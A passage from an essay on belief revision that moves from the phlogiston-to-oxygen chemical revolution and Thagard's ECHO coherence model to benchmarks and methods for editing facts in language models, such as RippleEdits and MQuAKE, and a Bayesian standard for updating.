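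The principle of minimal change is a poor guide to this episode. In the early 1780s Henry Cavendish found that "inflammable air" (hydrogen) and oxygen explode to form water. He had earlier thought inflammable air was pure phlogiston, but in 1784 he proposed that it was water with added phlogiston and that oxygen was water deprived of phlogiston. In his account, combining the two left plain water, and the rest of phlogiston chemistry could stay as it was. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, finds no contradictions in Cavendish's version. Cavendish thought phlogiston explained the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory did.

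Most chemists eventually followed Lavoisier, even though they could have kept far more of their beliefs by following Cavendish. The principle of minimal change is based on how much an agent gives up, not on how well the remaining beliefs explain anything.

### Thagard's theory and the program ECHO

Thagard (1989), in *Explanatory coherence*, proposed that people accept a hypothesis when it fits better overall with their other beliefs than its rivals do. Most of this fit comes from explanation. He revised the theory's seven principles later, and Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives them in roughly this form:

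- **Symmetry.** If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P.
- **Explanation.** A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
- **Analogy.** If two similar hypotheses explain two similar facts, the hypotheses cohere with each other, and so do the facts.
- **Data priority.** Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own, though people can still reject them.
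- **Contradiction.** Claims that contradict each other incohere, meaning that they resist being held together.
- **Competition.** Claims that separately explain the same fact also incohere, unless some explanation connects them. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have killed the dinosaurs, but scientists treat the two hypotheses as rivals.
- **Acceptability.** How acceptable a claim is depends on its coherence with all the others. A hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a little of the relevant evidence and nothing else explains the rest.

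Thagard's program ECHO turns these principles into a network. Each claim is a node with an *activation* between −1 (fully rejected) and 1 (fully accepted). A positive link joins two claims that cohere, and a negative link joins two that incohere. A special node, whose activation is always 1, has a positive link to each observation. The other nodes usually start at 0, and the program then updates all of them at once, over and over. On each cycle it first adds up a node's net input, which is the activation of every neighbour multiplied by the weight of the link to it:

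netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ

The node's new activation is then

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(1 − aⱼ(t)) if netⱼ > 0,

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) + 1) otherwise.

Here θ is a decay rate that pulls every activation back towards 0. The factors in brackets after netⱼ keep the activation between −1 and 1. Thagard's standard settings are 0.04 for a positive link, −0.06 for a negative link and 0.05 for θ.

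The network has *settled* when another cycle changes nothing. Setting aⱼ(t+1) equal to aⱼ(t) in the formula gives the settled activation:

aⱼ = netⱼ / (θ + |netⱼ|).

A node with no net input therefore settles at 0, and one with a net input of 0.05 settles at 0.5. A network may never settle, because activation can circulate through it indefinitely. Thagard found that his networks settled if the positive links were weak compared with the negative ones.

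### A small network worked by hand

The following network contains a simplified piece of the dispute about phlogiston.

- P: Whatever can burn contains phlogiston.
- M₁: A metal is its calx combined with phlogiston.
- M₂: Sulphur is its acid combined with phlogiston.
- N₁: A metal is a simple substance, and its calx is the metal combined with something from the air.
- N₂: Sulphur is a simple substance, and its acid is sulphur combined with something from the air.
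- E₁: A metal heated in air turns into a calx.
- E₂: Burning sulphur yields an acid.

P explains M₁ and M₂, since metals and sulphur can both burn. M₁ and N₁ contradict each other and each explain E₁, just as M₂ and N₂ contradict each other and each explain E₂. With Thagard's settings and every claim starting at 0, the network settles at the values in the first column of numbers below. It accepts the phlogiston claims and rejects their rivals only because P explains M₁ and M₂ while nothing explains N₁ and N₂.

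| Claim | At first | With P held at −1 | After P is released |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.44 | −1 | −0.28 |
| M₁ and M₂ | 0.48 | −0.51 | −0.25 |
| N₁ and N₂ | −0.14 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| E₁ and E₂ | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Now suppose that a chemist becomes certain that P is false, so we hold P at −1. On the next cycle, the net input to M₁ is

0.04(0.52) + 0.04(−1) − 0.06(−0.14) = −0.011,

and its activation falls from 0.48 to

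0.48(0.95) − 0.011(1.48) = 0.44.

As M₁ weakens, it suppresses N₁ less. N₁ rises above 0 on the fifteenth cycle, and M₁ falls below 0 on the seventeenth. Both M claims end below 0 (rejected) and both N claims end above 0 (accepted), while the observations lose little activation.

An agent that followed the AGM postulates could give up P and keep M₁, since metals could logically contain phlogiston even if some other burnable things did not. ECHO rejects M₁ because the claim has lost its explanation and another claim accounts for the same evidence. A rejected claim also has a negative activation, which counts against every claim that coheres with it. ECHO therefore tends to accept or reject a theory as a whole, which Thagard says is what usually happens in the history of science. He gives this effect of negative activations as one reason for letting activations go below 0.

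If we release P and let the network run again, P stays rejected, as the last column shows. The links and the evidence have not changed, so this network has two settled states, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts. Two chemists who agreed on all the evidence and on what explains what could therefore disagree about phlogiston, and neither would feel pressure to change their mind.

ECHO also handles much larger cases. Thagard's largest network in 1997 covered the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy and had 143 claims. Larger networks did not take more cycles to settle than smaller ones. He estimated that a standard probabilistic network for the same dispute would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, and that ECHO's links could supply only 469 of them. ECHO does not need these probabilities, but its activations are not credences, and the theory has no rule for converting an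 activation of 0.48 into betting odds.

### What Lavoisier's theory changed and what it kept

Thagard applied ECHO to Lavoisier's argument for oxygen. As in the small network, giving up phlogiston changed which substances counted as elements. Under the old theory, a metal was a compound and its calx was simpler, but under the new one the metal was simple and the calx was a compound of metal and oxygen. Sulphur and phosphorus likewise came to be seen as simple, and their acids as compounds. Water, which almost everyone had taken for an element, was reclassified as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. In *Elements of Chemistry* (1789), Lavoisier listed 33 simple substances, including 17 metals. He warned that he called them simple only because nobody had yet broken them down.

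The explanation of combustion changed too. Lavoisier thought that oxygen gas was a compound of an oxygen base and *caloric*, a weightless fluid of heat. In his account, the base combined with the burning body and the caloric escaped, which made the fire hot. Caloric was as unobservable as phlogiston, so it is wrong to describe the revolution as replacing an imaginary substance with a real one.

Much of the laboratory work survived the change of theory. In 1783 Joseph Priestley used a burning lens to heat a calx of lead in inflammable air. The calx turned to metal, and he concluded that it had absorbed the gas, which he took to be phlogiston. Lavoisier replied that the gas had drawn oxygen out of the calx and formed water with it. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so any water it made would have been easy to miss. He repeated it over mercury and found the water. Chemists on both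 sides could accept the procedure and the results, and disagree only about whether the calx had absorbed phlogiston or lost oxygen.

They could also keep many of the measurements. Lavoisier's allies reported that 15 grains of inflammable air burned in 85 grains of oxygen gave 100 grains of water. Priestley doubted the accuracy of such experiments, but he agreed that water appeared. He thought it had been in the gases all along. Lavoisier's table makes this kind of translation easy because it prints each substance's old name beside the new one, such as "dephlogisticated air" for oxygen and "phlogisticated air" for nitrogen.

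One false belief survived the change of theory. Georg Stahl, the chief author of the phlogiston theory, had held that a single substance makes acids acidic. Lavoisier kept that idea but identified the substance as oxygen, whose name means "acid-generator". This fitted the acids of sulphur and phosphorus, but nobody could extract any oxygen from muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid), as Cavendish pointed out in 1784. Lavoisier expected that better techniques would extract it. In his table, he listed the "muriatic radical", the substance that would remain once the oxygen was removed, as an element "still unknown".

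Muriatic acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. Lavoisier's followers thought that chlorine was muriatic acid with extra oxygen and called it oxymuriatic acid. In November 1810 Humphry Davy, in *On some of the Combinations of Oxymuriatic Gas and Oxygen*, told the Royal Society that chlorine was an element as far as anyone knew. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell dates the new doctrine to 1809 and credits Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Louis Jacques Thénard along with Davy. The mistake therefore lasted about twenty years after the *Elements*. Explanatory coherence gives a plausible reason. The claim that acids contain oxygen was linked to successful claims about sulphur and phosphorus, and that support could outweigh a failed prediction about one acid.

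### How quickly chemists changed their minds

Lavoisier began to form his views in 1772. He had few followers until 1783, and historians who otherwise disagree accept that his theory had little overall advantage before then. After he explained water as a compound, the theory spread fast among leading chemists. Whewell records that Claude-Louis Berthollet declared himself a convert in 1785. A new system of chemical names followed in 1787 and the *Elements* in 1789. Richard Kirwan, who had written a book defending phlogiston, gave it up in 1791.

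By 1796 Priestley was defending the phlogiston theory from exile in Pennsylvania. In *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water*, he wrote that there had been few revolutions in science "so great, so sudden, and so general". He hardly knew of anyone who still believed in it apart from his friends in Birmingham.

He had not simply refused to listen. He had earlier argued in favour of the view that water is a compound, and then changed his mind. His objections were specific:

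- Some calx of mercury turns back into metal when heated alone, and Lavoisier's side took this as proof that a calx is just metal plus air. Priestley replied that another calx of mercury needed inflammable air or charcoal as well.
- When steam passed over red-hot iron, the iron gained weight. If the gain was oxygen, he argued, the black product should go on to absorb more oxygen and turn into red rust, but it never did.
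- When he exploded pure oxygen and inflammable air together with a spark, he got nitrous acid as well as water.

The acid probably came from traces of nitrogen in his gases, although he believed he had removed them. He needed purer gases to settle the point and could not have done so by thinking harder about the theory.

Chang argues that Priestley was much less alone than he supposed, and names 24 chemists and other natural philosophers who did not fully accept Lavoisier's system. Eleven were committed opponents, including the geologist James Hutton and the engineer James Watt. Eight were undecided or wanted a compromise, often using oxygen to account for weights and phlogiston for what we would now call energy. The other five, including Davy, mostly belonged to a younger generation that found new faults in Lavoisier's chemistry. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society,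 advised the astronomer William Herschel to avoid the word "caloric" because the French system "already totters on its base".

This list makes the opposition look somewhat larger than it was after 1789. Three of the 24 had died by 1786, and Chang counts Berthollet among the undecided because he doubted the theory of acids, although he was one of Lavoisier's closest allies. Most of the younger critics did not want phlogiston back either. Still, the list shows that many chemists accepted one part of the new theory and rejected another, which counts against the claim that theories are accepted or rejected as wholes. Thagard wrote in 1990 that the vast majority of chemists had adopted Lavoisier's theory by 1789, and Chang quotes this as an example of the standard view he wants to correct.

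### Kuhn, Lakatos and Chang on why theories change

Thomas Kuhn used the chemical revolution as one of his main examples in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within a *paradigm*, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. When important puzzles go unsolved for long enough, scientists begin to lose confidence in the paradigm, a stage Kuhn called a *crisis*, and some start to work on a rival. Kuhn described the two paradigms as *incommensurable*, meaning that no neutral standard exists for comparing them. Their supporters care about different problems, judge solutions differently and may use the same words in different senses.

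On this view, Priestley could be unreasonable without making a mistake in logic. Kuhn wrote that a historian will not find a point at which such resistance "becomes illogical or unscientific". The small network with two settled states behaves similarly, but both of its states use the same links. Kuhn thought that the two sides would also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Chang objects that Kuhn explains why such disputes last but not why they end. It is unclear what reason everyone else had to convert if Priestley had no decisive one.

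Imre Lakatos divided a research programme into a *hard core* of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. The hard core resembles the most entrenched beliefs in AGM theory, except that its supporters protect it by choice. Cavendish's response to the discovery about water fits this description well, since he kept phlogiston and changed his account of what inflammable air was.

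Lakatos judged such adjustments by whether they led to new predictions that came true. He called a programme progressive if it kept producing such predictions, and degenerating if it only explained other people's discoveries after the fact. In 1976 Alan Musgrave used this test to argue that chemists were right to abandon phlogiston after 1783. The theory had made successful predictions until then, including Priestley's with the calx of lead, but it made none afterwards.

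Chang considers Musgrave's account the best philosophical account of the revolution but still rejects it. Musgrave's main example of a successful prediction by Lavoisier after 1783 is that iron left in water should rust and release hydrogen. Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory implies the same result, because iron that gives its phlogiston to water turns the water into inflammable air (hydrogen). Lavoisier had also expected hydrogen to burn to an acid, and tried to make one in 1777 and again in 1781–82, so his account of water was an adjustment made after the fact. His prediction about muriatic acid also failed. Chang concludes that the contest was close by Lakatos's test.

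If the contest was close, chemists may have dropped phlogiston too early. According to a review in Chemistry World, Chang argues in his book *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that they did, and that scientists then in effect brought it back under other names. He thinks science does better when it keeps several systems going in the same field. The loose use of "phlogiston" for what we now call energy suggests what chemists might have gained by keeping both theories.

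A good reply to this is that by the 1780s several phlogistonists identified phlogiston with hydrogen or with something in it, and hydrogen stayed in chemistry, so anything they had learned about it under the old name was still available. It is also hard to know what a second system would have discovered, since nobody kept one going on any scale. Jacoby's *The Chemical Revolution and Perspectivism* contrasts Chang's pluralism with the sociological reading in Kusch's *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (2015).

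Chang's explanation of why phlogiston never returned is more persuasive than his case for keeping it. The old chemistry relied on *principles*, substances that give their properties to whatever they combine with, as phlogiston made things burnable. Over the eighteenth century, chemists gradually came to treat matter as building blocks that combine and separate without changing their weight. Phlogiston fitted badly into that picture, as did caloric and the acid-making role of oxygen, both of which chemists later abandoned. On this account, Lavoisier's theory succeeded largely because chemists were slowly changing their idea of what a substance was, a change he had only partly made himself. This also explains why phlogiston did not return when chemists rejected so many of his ideas.

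### Objections to ECHO

The most serious objection is that the person who builds the network chooses its links, and the links determine the result. The small network above, for example, contains a general claim about phlogiston that explains M₁ and M₂, but no general claim about oxygen. If we add one that explains N₁ and N₂, with links of the same strength, the two sides become symmetric, and a network that starts from 0 ends in a tie.

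The weight a metal gains when heated could then break the tie, depending on which theories we count as explaining it. Lavoisier's theory explains it directly. Priestley and Cavendish could also explain it by supposing that the metal absorbs water as it loses phlogiston. Because their explanation needs an extra hypothesis, ECHO would weaken the links between phlogiston theory and the weight gain but not remove them. Leaving these links out of the model would make the case for oxygen look stronger than it did to the chemists involved.

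Thagard answers that the modeller should include only explanations that scientists actually proposed. A physicist could not claim that general relativity and today's baseball scores jointly explain the motion of the planets, even though the two together imply everything that relativity implies. This rules out invented links, but it leaves open whose explanations to include. Thagard based his case on Lavoisier's own argument, and Lavoisier had little reason to dwell on the difficulties with his theory. For example, gunpowder burns well without any air. It contains oxygen, but in solid form, so on Lavoisier's theory it should hold little caloric to release as heat. Berthollet raised this problem before he converted to Lavoisier's theory.

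Critics have also questioned the program's numerical settings. Thagard replied by running most of his main examples 1,000 times, varying excitation, inhibition and decay between 0.01 and 0.1. The program performed well as long as excitation stayed low relative to inhibition. He now uses the same settings for every case, so he cannot tune them to get the answer he wants. This is a good defence of the settings but not of the choice of links, which the tests did not vary. The philosopher Theo Kuipers objected more broadly that the theory does not reflect how scientists work. *Direct connectionistic methods for scientific theory formation* responds by proposing a network built directly from the input, without first deriving coherence relations from Thagard's principles.

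Language models offer another way to take the choice away from the modeller. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (2025) generates sets of claims for which the correct network is known, gives the claims to language models in ordinary English and checks whether the models can reconstruct the links. Reasoning models gave promising results from a single prompt. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) describes a system in which a language model extracts the claims from an argument and draws the links between them. A separate program then divides the claims into accepted and rejected sets so that the whole is as coherent as possible.

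Dividing the work this way makes sense, because judging whether two sentences fit together is a local task, while finding the best overall set is a search problem that conventional software handles well. But the links in these networks stand for consistency, which is weaker than explanation. "Metals are simple substances" is consistent with "the Moon causes tides", but neither explains the other. A language model is also not a neutral judge of the chemical revolution, because most of what it has read about phlogiston comes from textbooks and histories written after Lavoisier's theory won. Chang criticises those histories for leaving out what the theory could not explain.

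## Editing one fact: benchmarks of its logical consequences

Many experiments on belief change in language models start with a single fact, such as which football team Lionel Messi plays for. The consequences of changing such a fact are easier to identify than those of abandoning phlogiston, since chemists never fully agreed on what should follow from that. Researchers usually write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, so that (Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain) becomes (Messi, team, Inter Miami). Early tests of knowledge editing checked that the model gave the new object when a question was reworded and that its answers about unrelated subjects stayed the same. A model could pass these tests and still say that Messi plays in the French league.

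Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits to catch such cases (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023). They defined an edit's ripple effects as the further changes it requires, and its *severity* as the number of facts it affects. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would be a mild edit, while moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe one, since the Colosseum would then be in France and people in Rome might speak another language.

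### Six tests for one edit

Suppose that an edit makes a man called Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince. RippleEdits has six criteria for the result:

| Criterion | Example question | What the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because being a sibling is symmetric |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
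| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

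Logical generalisation, composition and aliasing test whether the model draws the conclusions it should, as the Closure postulate of AGM theory requires. Preservation and relation specificity test whether it keeps the beliefs it should, which the basic AGM postulates barely require. In compositionality I, the chain starts with the new fact and continues to a fact the model had already learned about Carminowe. In compositionality II, the chain starts with a fact the model had already learned about the record label and ends with the new fact.

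Even an edit this small has more than one reasonable outcome. One of Cohen and colleagues' logical rules is that siblings have the same mother, so Prince would have the same mother as Carminowe. But in their example of relation specificity, Prince's mother stays the same. The two men might also be half-brothers. Other consequences are only probable. Playing for Inter Miami makes it likely but not certain that Messi lives in the United States. Benchmark builders have to choose one answer, and a model that reasonably chooses another is marked wrong.

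### How the questions are made

Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores knowledge as triples. They collected three sets:

- 2,000 **recent** facts, which had entered or changed in Wikidata in the months after July 2022. These are real updates for a model whose training ended earlier.
- 1,000 **random** facts, about subjects ranging from obscure to well known.
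- 1,000 **popular** facts, about subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the thousand most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

The false edits in the random and popular sets replace a fact's object with another of the same type. For example, the capital of France might become London, and Bill Gates's spouse might become Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina.

The benchmark covers only 54 relations. For each one, the team listed by hand the other relations that depend on it, wrote rules for working out the new answers, and wrote a template that turns a triple into a sentence. A program then looked up the surrounding facts in Wikidata and produced between 19 and 27 questions per edit on average. When the team checked 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

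Before scoring a model, they dropped every question that depended on something the model did not know before the edit, because a model that cannot name a woman's children cannot be expected to name her new son's siblings. They also dropped every failed edit, where the model did not give the new object when asked for it directly. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, an average of 717 of the 1,000 random edits remained after this filtering, with about a third of their questions.

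### The first results, and the effect of popularity

The team tested three methods that alter a model's weights. ROME edits a fact in one layer, MEMIT extends this to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to turn each correction into a weight change. Averaged over the six criteria, these methods scored between 38% and 66%. The models are long out of date, so the scores are now of historical interest.

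*In-context editing*, a much simpler method, did best overall. It puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question. On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, it beat ROME by an average of 29 points. On GPT-3, a larger model whose weights the team could not edit, it scored between 78% and 90% on the three sets.

The models could therefore often work out what followed from a new fact when the prompt stated it. This supports Hase and colleagues' suspicion that the editing method is partly to blame when a change to one fact doesn't spread to its consequences. The result is weaker evidence about what the models believe, since a model told to "imagine that" something is true may only be pretending.

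The result that bears most on foundational beliefs is the difference between random and popular subjects. On logical generalisation, edits to popular subjects did worse with every combination below:

| Model and method | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, edited with ROME | 53.8% | 5.5% |
| LLaMA, edited with ROME | 54.3% | 22.0% |
| LLaMA, fact stated in the prompt | 71.1% | 57.2% |
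| GPT-3, fact stated in the prompt | 69.0% | 31.0% |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts are connected to them. In Wikidata, the popular subjects have an average of 115 facts each, and the random ones have 13. The benchmark does not include more logical-generalisation questions about popular subjects, so the drop means that the model gets a smaller share of the consequences right, not just that it has more of them to get right.

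Another explanation is that the old facts about famous people appear many times in the training data, which might make them hard to dislodge even if nothing else depended on them. The filters also complicate the comparison, because for GPT-J they kept 76% of the questions about popular subjects but only 34% of those about random ones. A better test would compare severe and mild edits to the same subject, such as changing Rome's country and changing its mayor. A belief about a famous subject also need not be foundational. A great deal is known about Prince, but little of it depends on how many siblings he has. The popularity effect is a reason to expect trouble with foundational beliefs, but it doesn't measure how much there would be.

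Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures from each of six combinations of model and editing method. The model gave its old answer in only 10% to 32% of them. In the rest, it produced something new and wrong or declined to answer, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery". For LLaMA edited with ROME, 20.5% of failures were old answers, 45% were refusals and 34.5% were new errors or irrelevant text. With in-context editing, refusals rose to 71% and new errors fell to 18%.

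A refusal resembles what AGM theory calls contraction, because the model has given up the old conclusion without reaching the new one, and this is sometimes reasonable. A new error is worse. It is also harder to guard against than the old answer, because the editor can check for the old answer but may not know which wrong answer to expect.

### Longer chains

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which tests whether a model also changes its answers to questions that depend on an edited fact. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should change its answer to who the prime minister's spouse is. The questions chain together two, three or four facts, and a single question may depend on several edits. Each question comes in three wordings, and a model passes if it answers any one of them correctly.

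This design exposed a wide gap between repeating a new fact and using it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured that gap again on a revised version of the benchmark. After being edited with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new fact 61.5% of the time when asked directly but answered only 12.5% of the chained questions correctly. For GPT-J, the figures were 52.5% and 23.2%.

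Longer chains were not always harder. The best method on GPT-J edits only the parts of the network involved in multi-step recall. Its accuracy was 64.6% on two-step questions, 49.4% on three-step questions and 66.3% on four-step questions. If models failed only because each extra step added a chance of error, the four-step questions should have been the hardest.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) suggests a possible reason. Some chains end at the edited fact, as in compositionality II, so the correct answer is the phrase the edit trained the model to produce. Others continue from the edited fact to a fact the model learned before the edit. If an edit makes a woman a citizen of Japan and the question asks for her country's head of state, "Japan" is only an intermediate step. Of 300 two-step test cases, Shi found that 241 ended at the new fact. Models edited by ordinary finetuning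 answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly, but only about 30% of questions that continued from the new fact. When they failed on the second kind, they often gave the intermediate answer. An overall score on MQuAKE therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions.

The original answer key also had faults. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that, in the 3,000-question subset most researchers used, 998 answers became wrong when all the edits were applied together, because an edit meant for one question changed a fact that another relied on. *MQuAKE-Remastered*, by Zhong, Lu and colleagues, argues in its subtitle that the field can only advance with reliable evaluations.

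In-context editing did poorly on these longer questions without worked examples. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, found that Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, correctly answered 20.6% of MQuAKE's questions about made-up edits when the prompt only stated the new fact. Adding "think step by step" made no difference. Adding five worked examples, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer, raised the score to 87.3%. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with its format. On RippleEdits, the advantage of prompting over ROME depended on how well the model used prompts. Stating the new fact scored 82.0% with Vicuna, against 68.7% for ROME, but only 26.1% with GPT-J, against 48.4% for ROME.

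### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have made clear progress on MQuAKE, though mostly on small models. Shi compared several methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using only questions that continue from the new fact and not letting the models write out their reasoning. The unedited models answered 51% to 54% of these questions correctly from their original facts, so even a perfect edit might not reach 100%. CaKE, which trains a model on practice questions about each new fact, scored 27% to 34%, no better than ordinary finetuning. Shi's own method, which makes the model represent the new fact internally as it would if it had read about it, scored 62% to 71%. On a model with 14 billion weights, it reached 78%, compared with 61% for the unedited model using its original facts.

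The marking was lenient, counting an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. When Shi also rejected answers that named the old answer or the intermediate step, the new method's score fell to 45–53% on the three smaller models. That was still higher than the 30–37% these models scored with their original knowledge under the same rule.

These gains have not carried over to every form of the task. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports results on a version of MQuAKE that presents new facts as running text instead of triples. On Qwen2.5, MEMIT averaged 3.5% and AlphaEdit, a later method designed to protect existing knowledge, averaged 7.8%. The best method tested averaged 27.3% on Qwen2.5 and 13.9% on Qwen3.

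Short answers can also hide a failed edit. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let edited models keep writing. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might say the tower is there, then deny it a sentence or two later and say it is in Paris. The team asked direct questions and questions that mentioned both the old and new answers. Across the two kinds of question, models contradicted themselves in nearly 30% of cases after editing with AlphaEdit, and in up to 47.3% with another method.

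Li and colleagues then made an unedited Qwen2.5 begin its answer with the new fact, and it went on to deny the fact 95.6% of the time. They take this as proof that overwriting isolated facts is flawed in principle, but it tells us little about edited models, because a model that still believes the tower is in Paris ought to correct a sentence that says otherwise. In their next, more informative test, the prompt also explained how the change came about, such as through a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the tower and move it, and the rate of denial fell to 6.6%. The story presents the new fact as a change in the world, which logicians call an update, so the model can keep its old knowledge as true of the past. Li and colleagues also trained models to reason from such stories without having them in the prompt, and these models scored up to 83.5% on MQuAKE's chained questions.

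Edited models still do poorly on logical generalisation for popular subjects in RippleEdits under the usual procedure. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores of 19% for MEMIT, 21% for AlphaEdit and 26% for its own method, from 100 edits. All three scored zero on compositionality II. Shi's results help to explain this, because AlphaEdit ties the new fact to the subject's name, so the edit rarely has any effect when a question describes the subject without naming it. Shi's method scored higher on compositionality I, between 49% and 63%.

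Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, obtained similar scores with MEMIT, at 19% on Llama-3 and 6% on Qwen2.5. The higher score does not show that edits spread better in Llama-3, because the score counts only successful edits, and just 44% of edits succeeded in Llama-3, compared with 99% in Qwen2.5. If the easiest edits are the ones that succeed, Llama-3 was scored on an easier set.

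Park and Jo's other results show how misleading this can be. They also edited LLaDA, a model that generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Standard MEMIT succeeded with 18% of edits and scored 33% on logical generalisation. An improved version succeeded with 58% but scored only 14%. This apparent decline may come entirely from the choice of edits, because both versions scored 33% on the edits where both succeeded. Only nine of those edits had questions to compare, so this does not prove that the versions are equally good.

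Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* by counting every requested edit. They tested 839 popular edits and obtained much higher scores. On Llama 3, logical generalisation was 53.8% for ROME, 60.5% for AlphaEdit and 72.1% for their own method. However, they also gave every method a set of neighbouring facts as further edits, including consequences they had worked out in advance. High scores may therefore partly reflect recall of consequences the model was taught, whereas the older tests required it to infer them.

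Huang and colleagues also measured how often edits changed facts that should have stayed the same. On GPT-J, averaged over five methods, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but the models also went from right to wrong on 64.7% of the facts that should not have changed. AlphaEdit did worst on the second measure, at 71.2%, although Shi found that it preserved between 93% and 99% of the other facts he tested. The two results may be compatible, because Shi tested facts about other subjects, while Huang and colleagues tested facts close to the edit, such as the same person's nationality. The damage seems to be concentrated near the edit, so a test of unrelated facts would miss it.

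None of these experiments edited a frontier model, because outside researchers cannot change the weights of the strongest models. In-context editing works with any model, but the in-context scores reported here are from 2023 and 2024. Current models would probably do much better on questions that take two to four steps, especially if they could reason before answering.

### What a table of facts leaves out

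RippleEdits covers consequences within two steps of an edit. Cohen and colleagues point out that it does not check whether editing the capital of France also changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. Such a check is hard to build because there are many distant facts and no automatic way to tell which ones an edit should affect. MQuAKE covers up to four steps, but each step still only requires looking up an object for a given subject and relation. Both benchmarks also mark each answer right or wrong, so neither suits consequences that should only become more or less likely.

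Scientific theories don't fit this format well, because an edit to a triple replaces one object with another but keeps the same relations and kinds of things. Replacing "phlogiston" with "oxygen" in a list of facts would not produce Lavoisier's chemistry, which also changed which substances counted as elements.

Triples also leave out the reasons for a belief. A table that lists the museum's opening days and the ferry's timetable doesn't record that the traveller got both from her guidebook. A program that generates questions from the table would therefore never include one about what she should still believe once she learns that the book is unreliable.

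These benchmarks do not test value judgments at all. If someone edited a model to believe that lobsters cannot suffer, such a benchmark could check whether the model applied the new fact to lobsters under their Latin name and still knew where they live, but it would not test whether the model still objected to boiling them alive.

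## Editing one fact: comparison with an ideal Bayesian reasoner

Most consequences of a belief are likely rather than certain. If Arthur Green studied at an architecture school, he is probably an architect. RippleEdits and MQuAKE can't test whether an edit changes the probability of such a consequence by the right amount. Researchers usually use Bayesian probability theory to calculate the right amount.

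### The Bayesian standard

Call Arthur's school the *upstream* fact and his occupation the *downstream* fact. The probability of a downstream fact d is a sum over all the possible upstream facts u:

P(d) = Σᵤ P(d | u) · P(u).

Suppose that Arthur went to either school A or school B, and that 60% of A's graduates become architects, compared with 10% of B's. If the credence in A is 0.9, then

P(architect) = 0.6(0.9) + 0.1(0.1) = 0.55.

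Now an edit lowers the credence in A to 0.05. The two schools still produce architects at the same rates, so

P(architect) = 0.6(0.05) + 0.1(0.95) = 0.125.

An edited model that still gives 0.55 has not updated the probability, and one that gives 0 has lowered it too far. A test that checked only Arthur's most likely occupation would miss the second mistake.

With two schools, the change in P(architect) equals the change in P(A) multiplied by the gap P(architect | A) − P(architect | B). Here, the change is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. This gap measures how much one belief depends on another. Many beliefs depend heavily on a foundational one, so overturning it should cause large changes in many of them.

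The usual argument for this standard is that an agent whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets, called a *Dutch book*, that together are certain to lose money. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.6 in one outcome and 0.5 in the only alternative. The agent would pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the first outcome occurs, and 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the second does. It would spend 1.1 and get back 1, whichever outcome occurs.

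### An artificial world with known answers

Nobody knows the exact probability that a real person is an architect given everything a language model has read, so Hase and colleagues built an artificial dataset for which they could calculate such probabilities. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, covering ten relations, and paired the relations so that one influenced the other. For example, a person's school influenced their occupation, and their place of birth influenced their citizenship. Each fact appeared in ten sentences, at least six of which gave the true answer. Other sentences used "and", "or" and "not", or stated that a claim was true or false. The team trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on only this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

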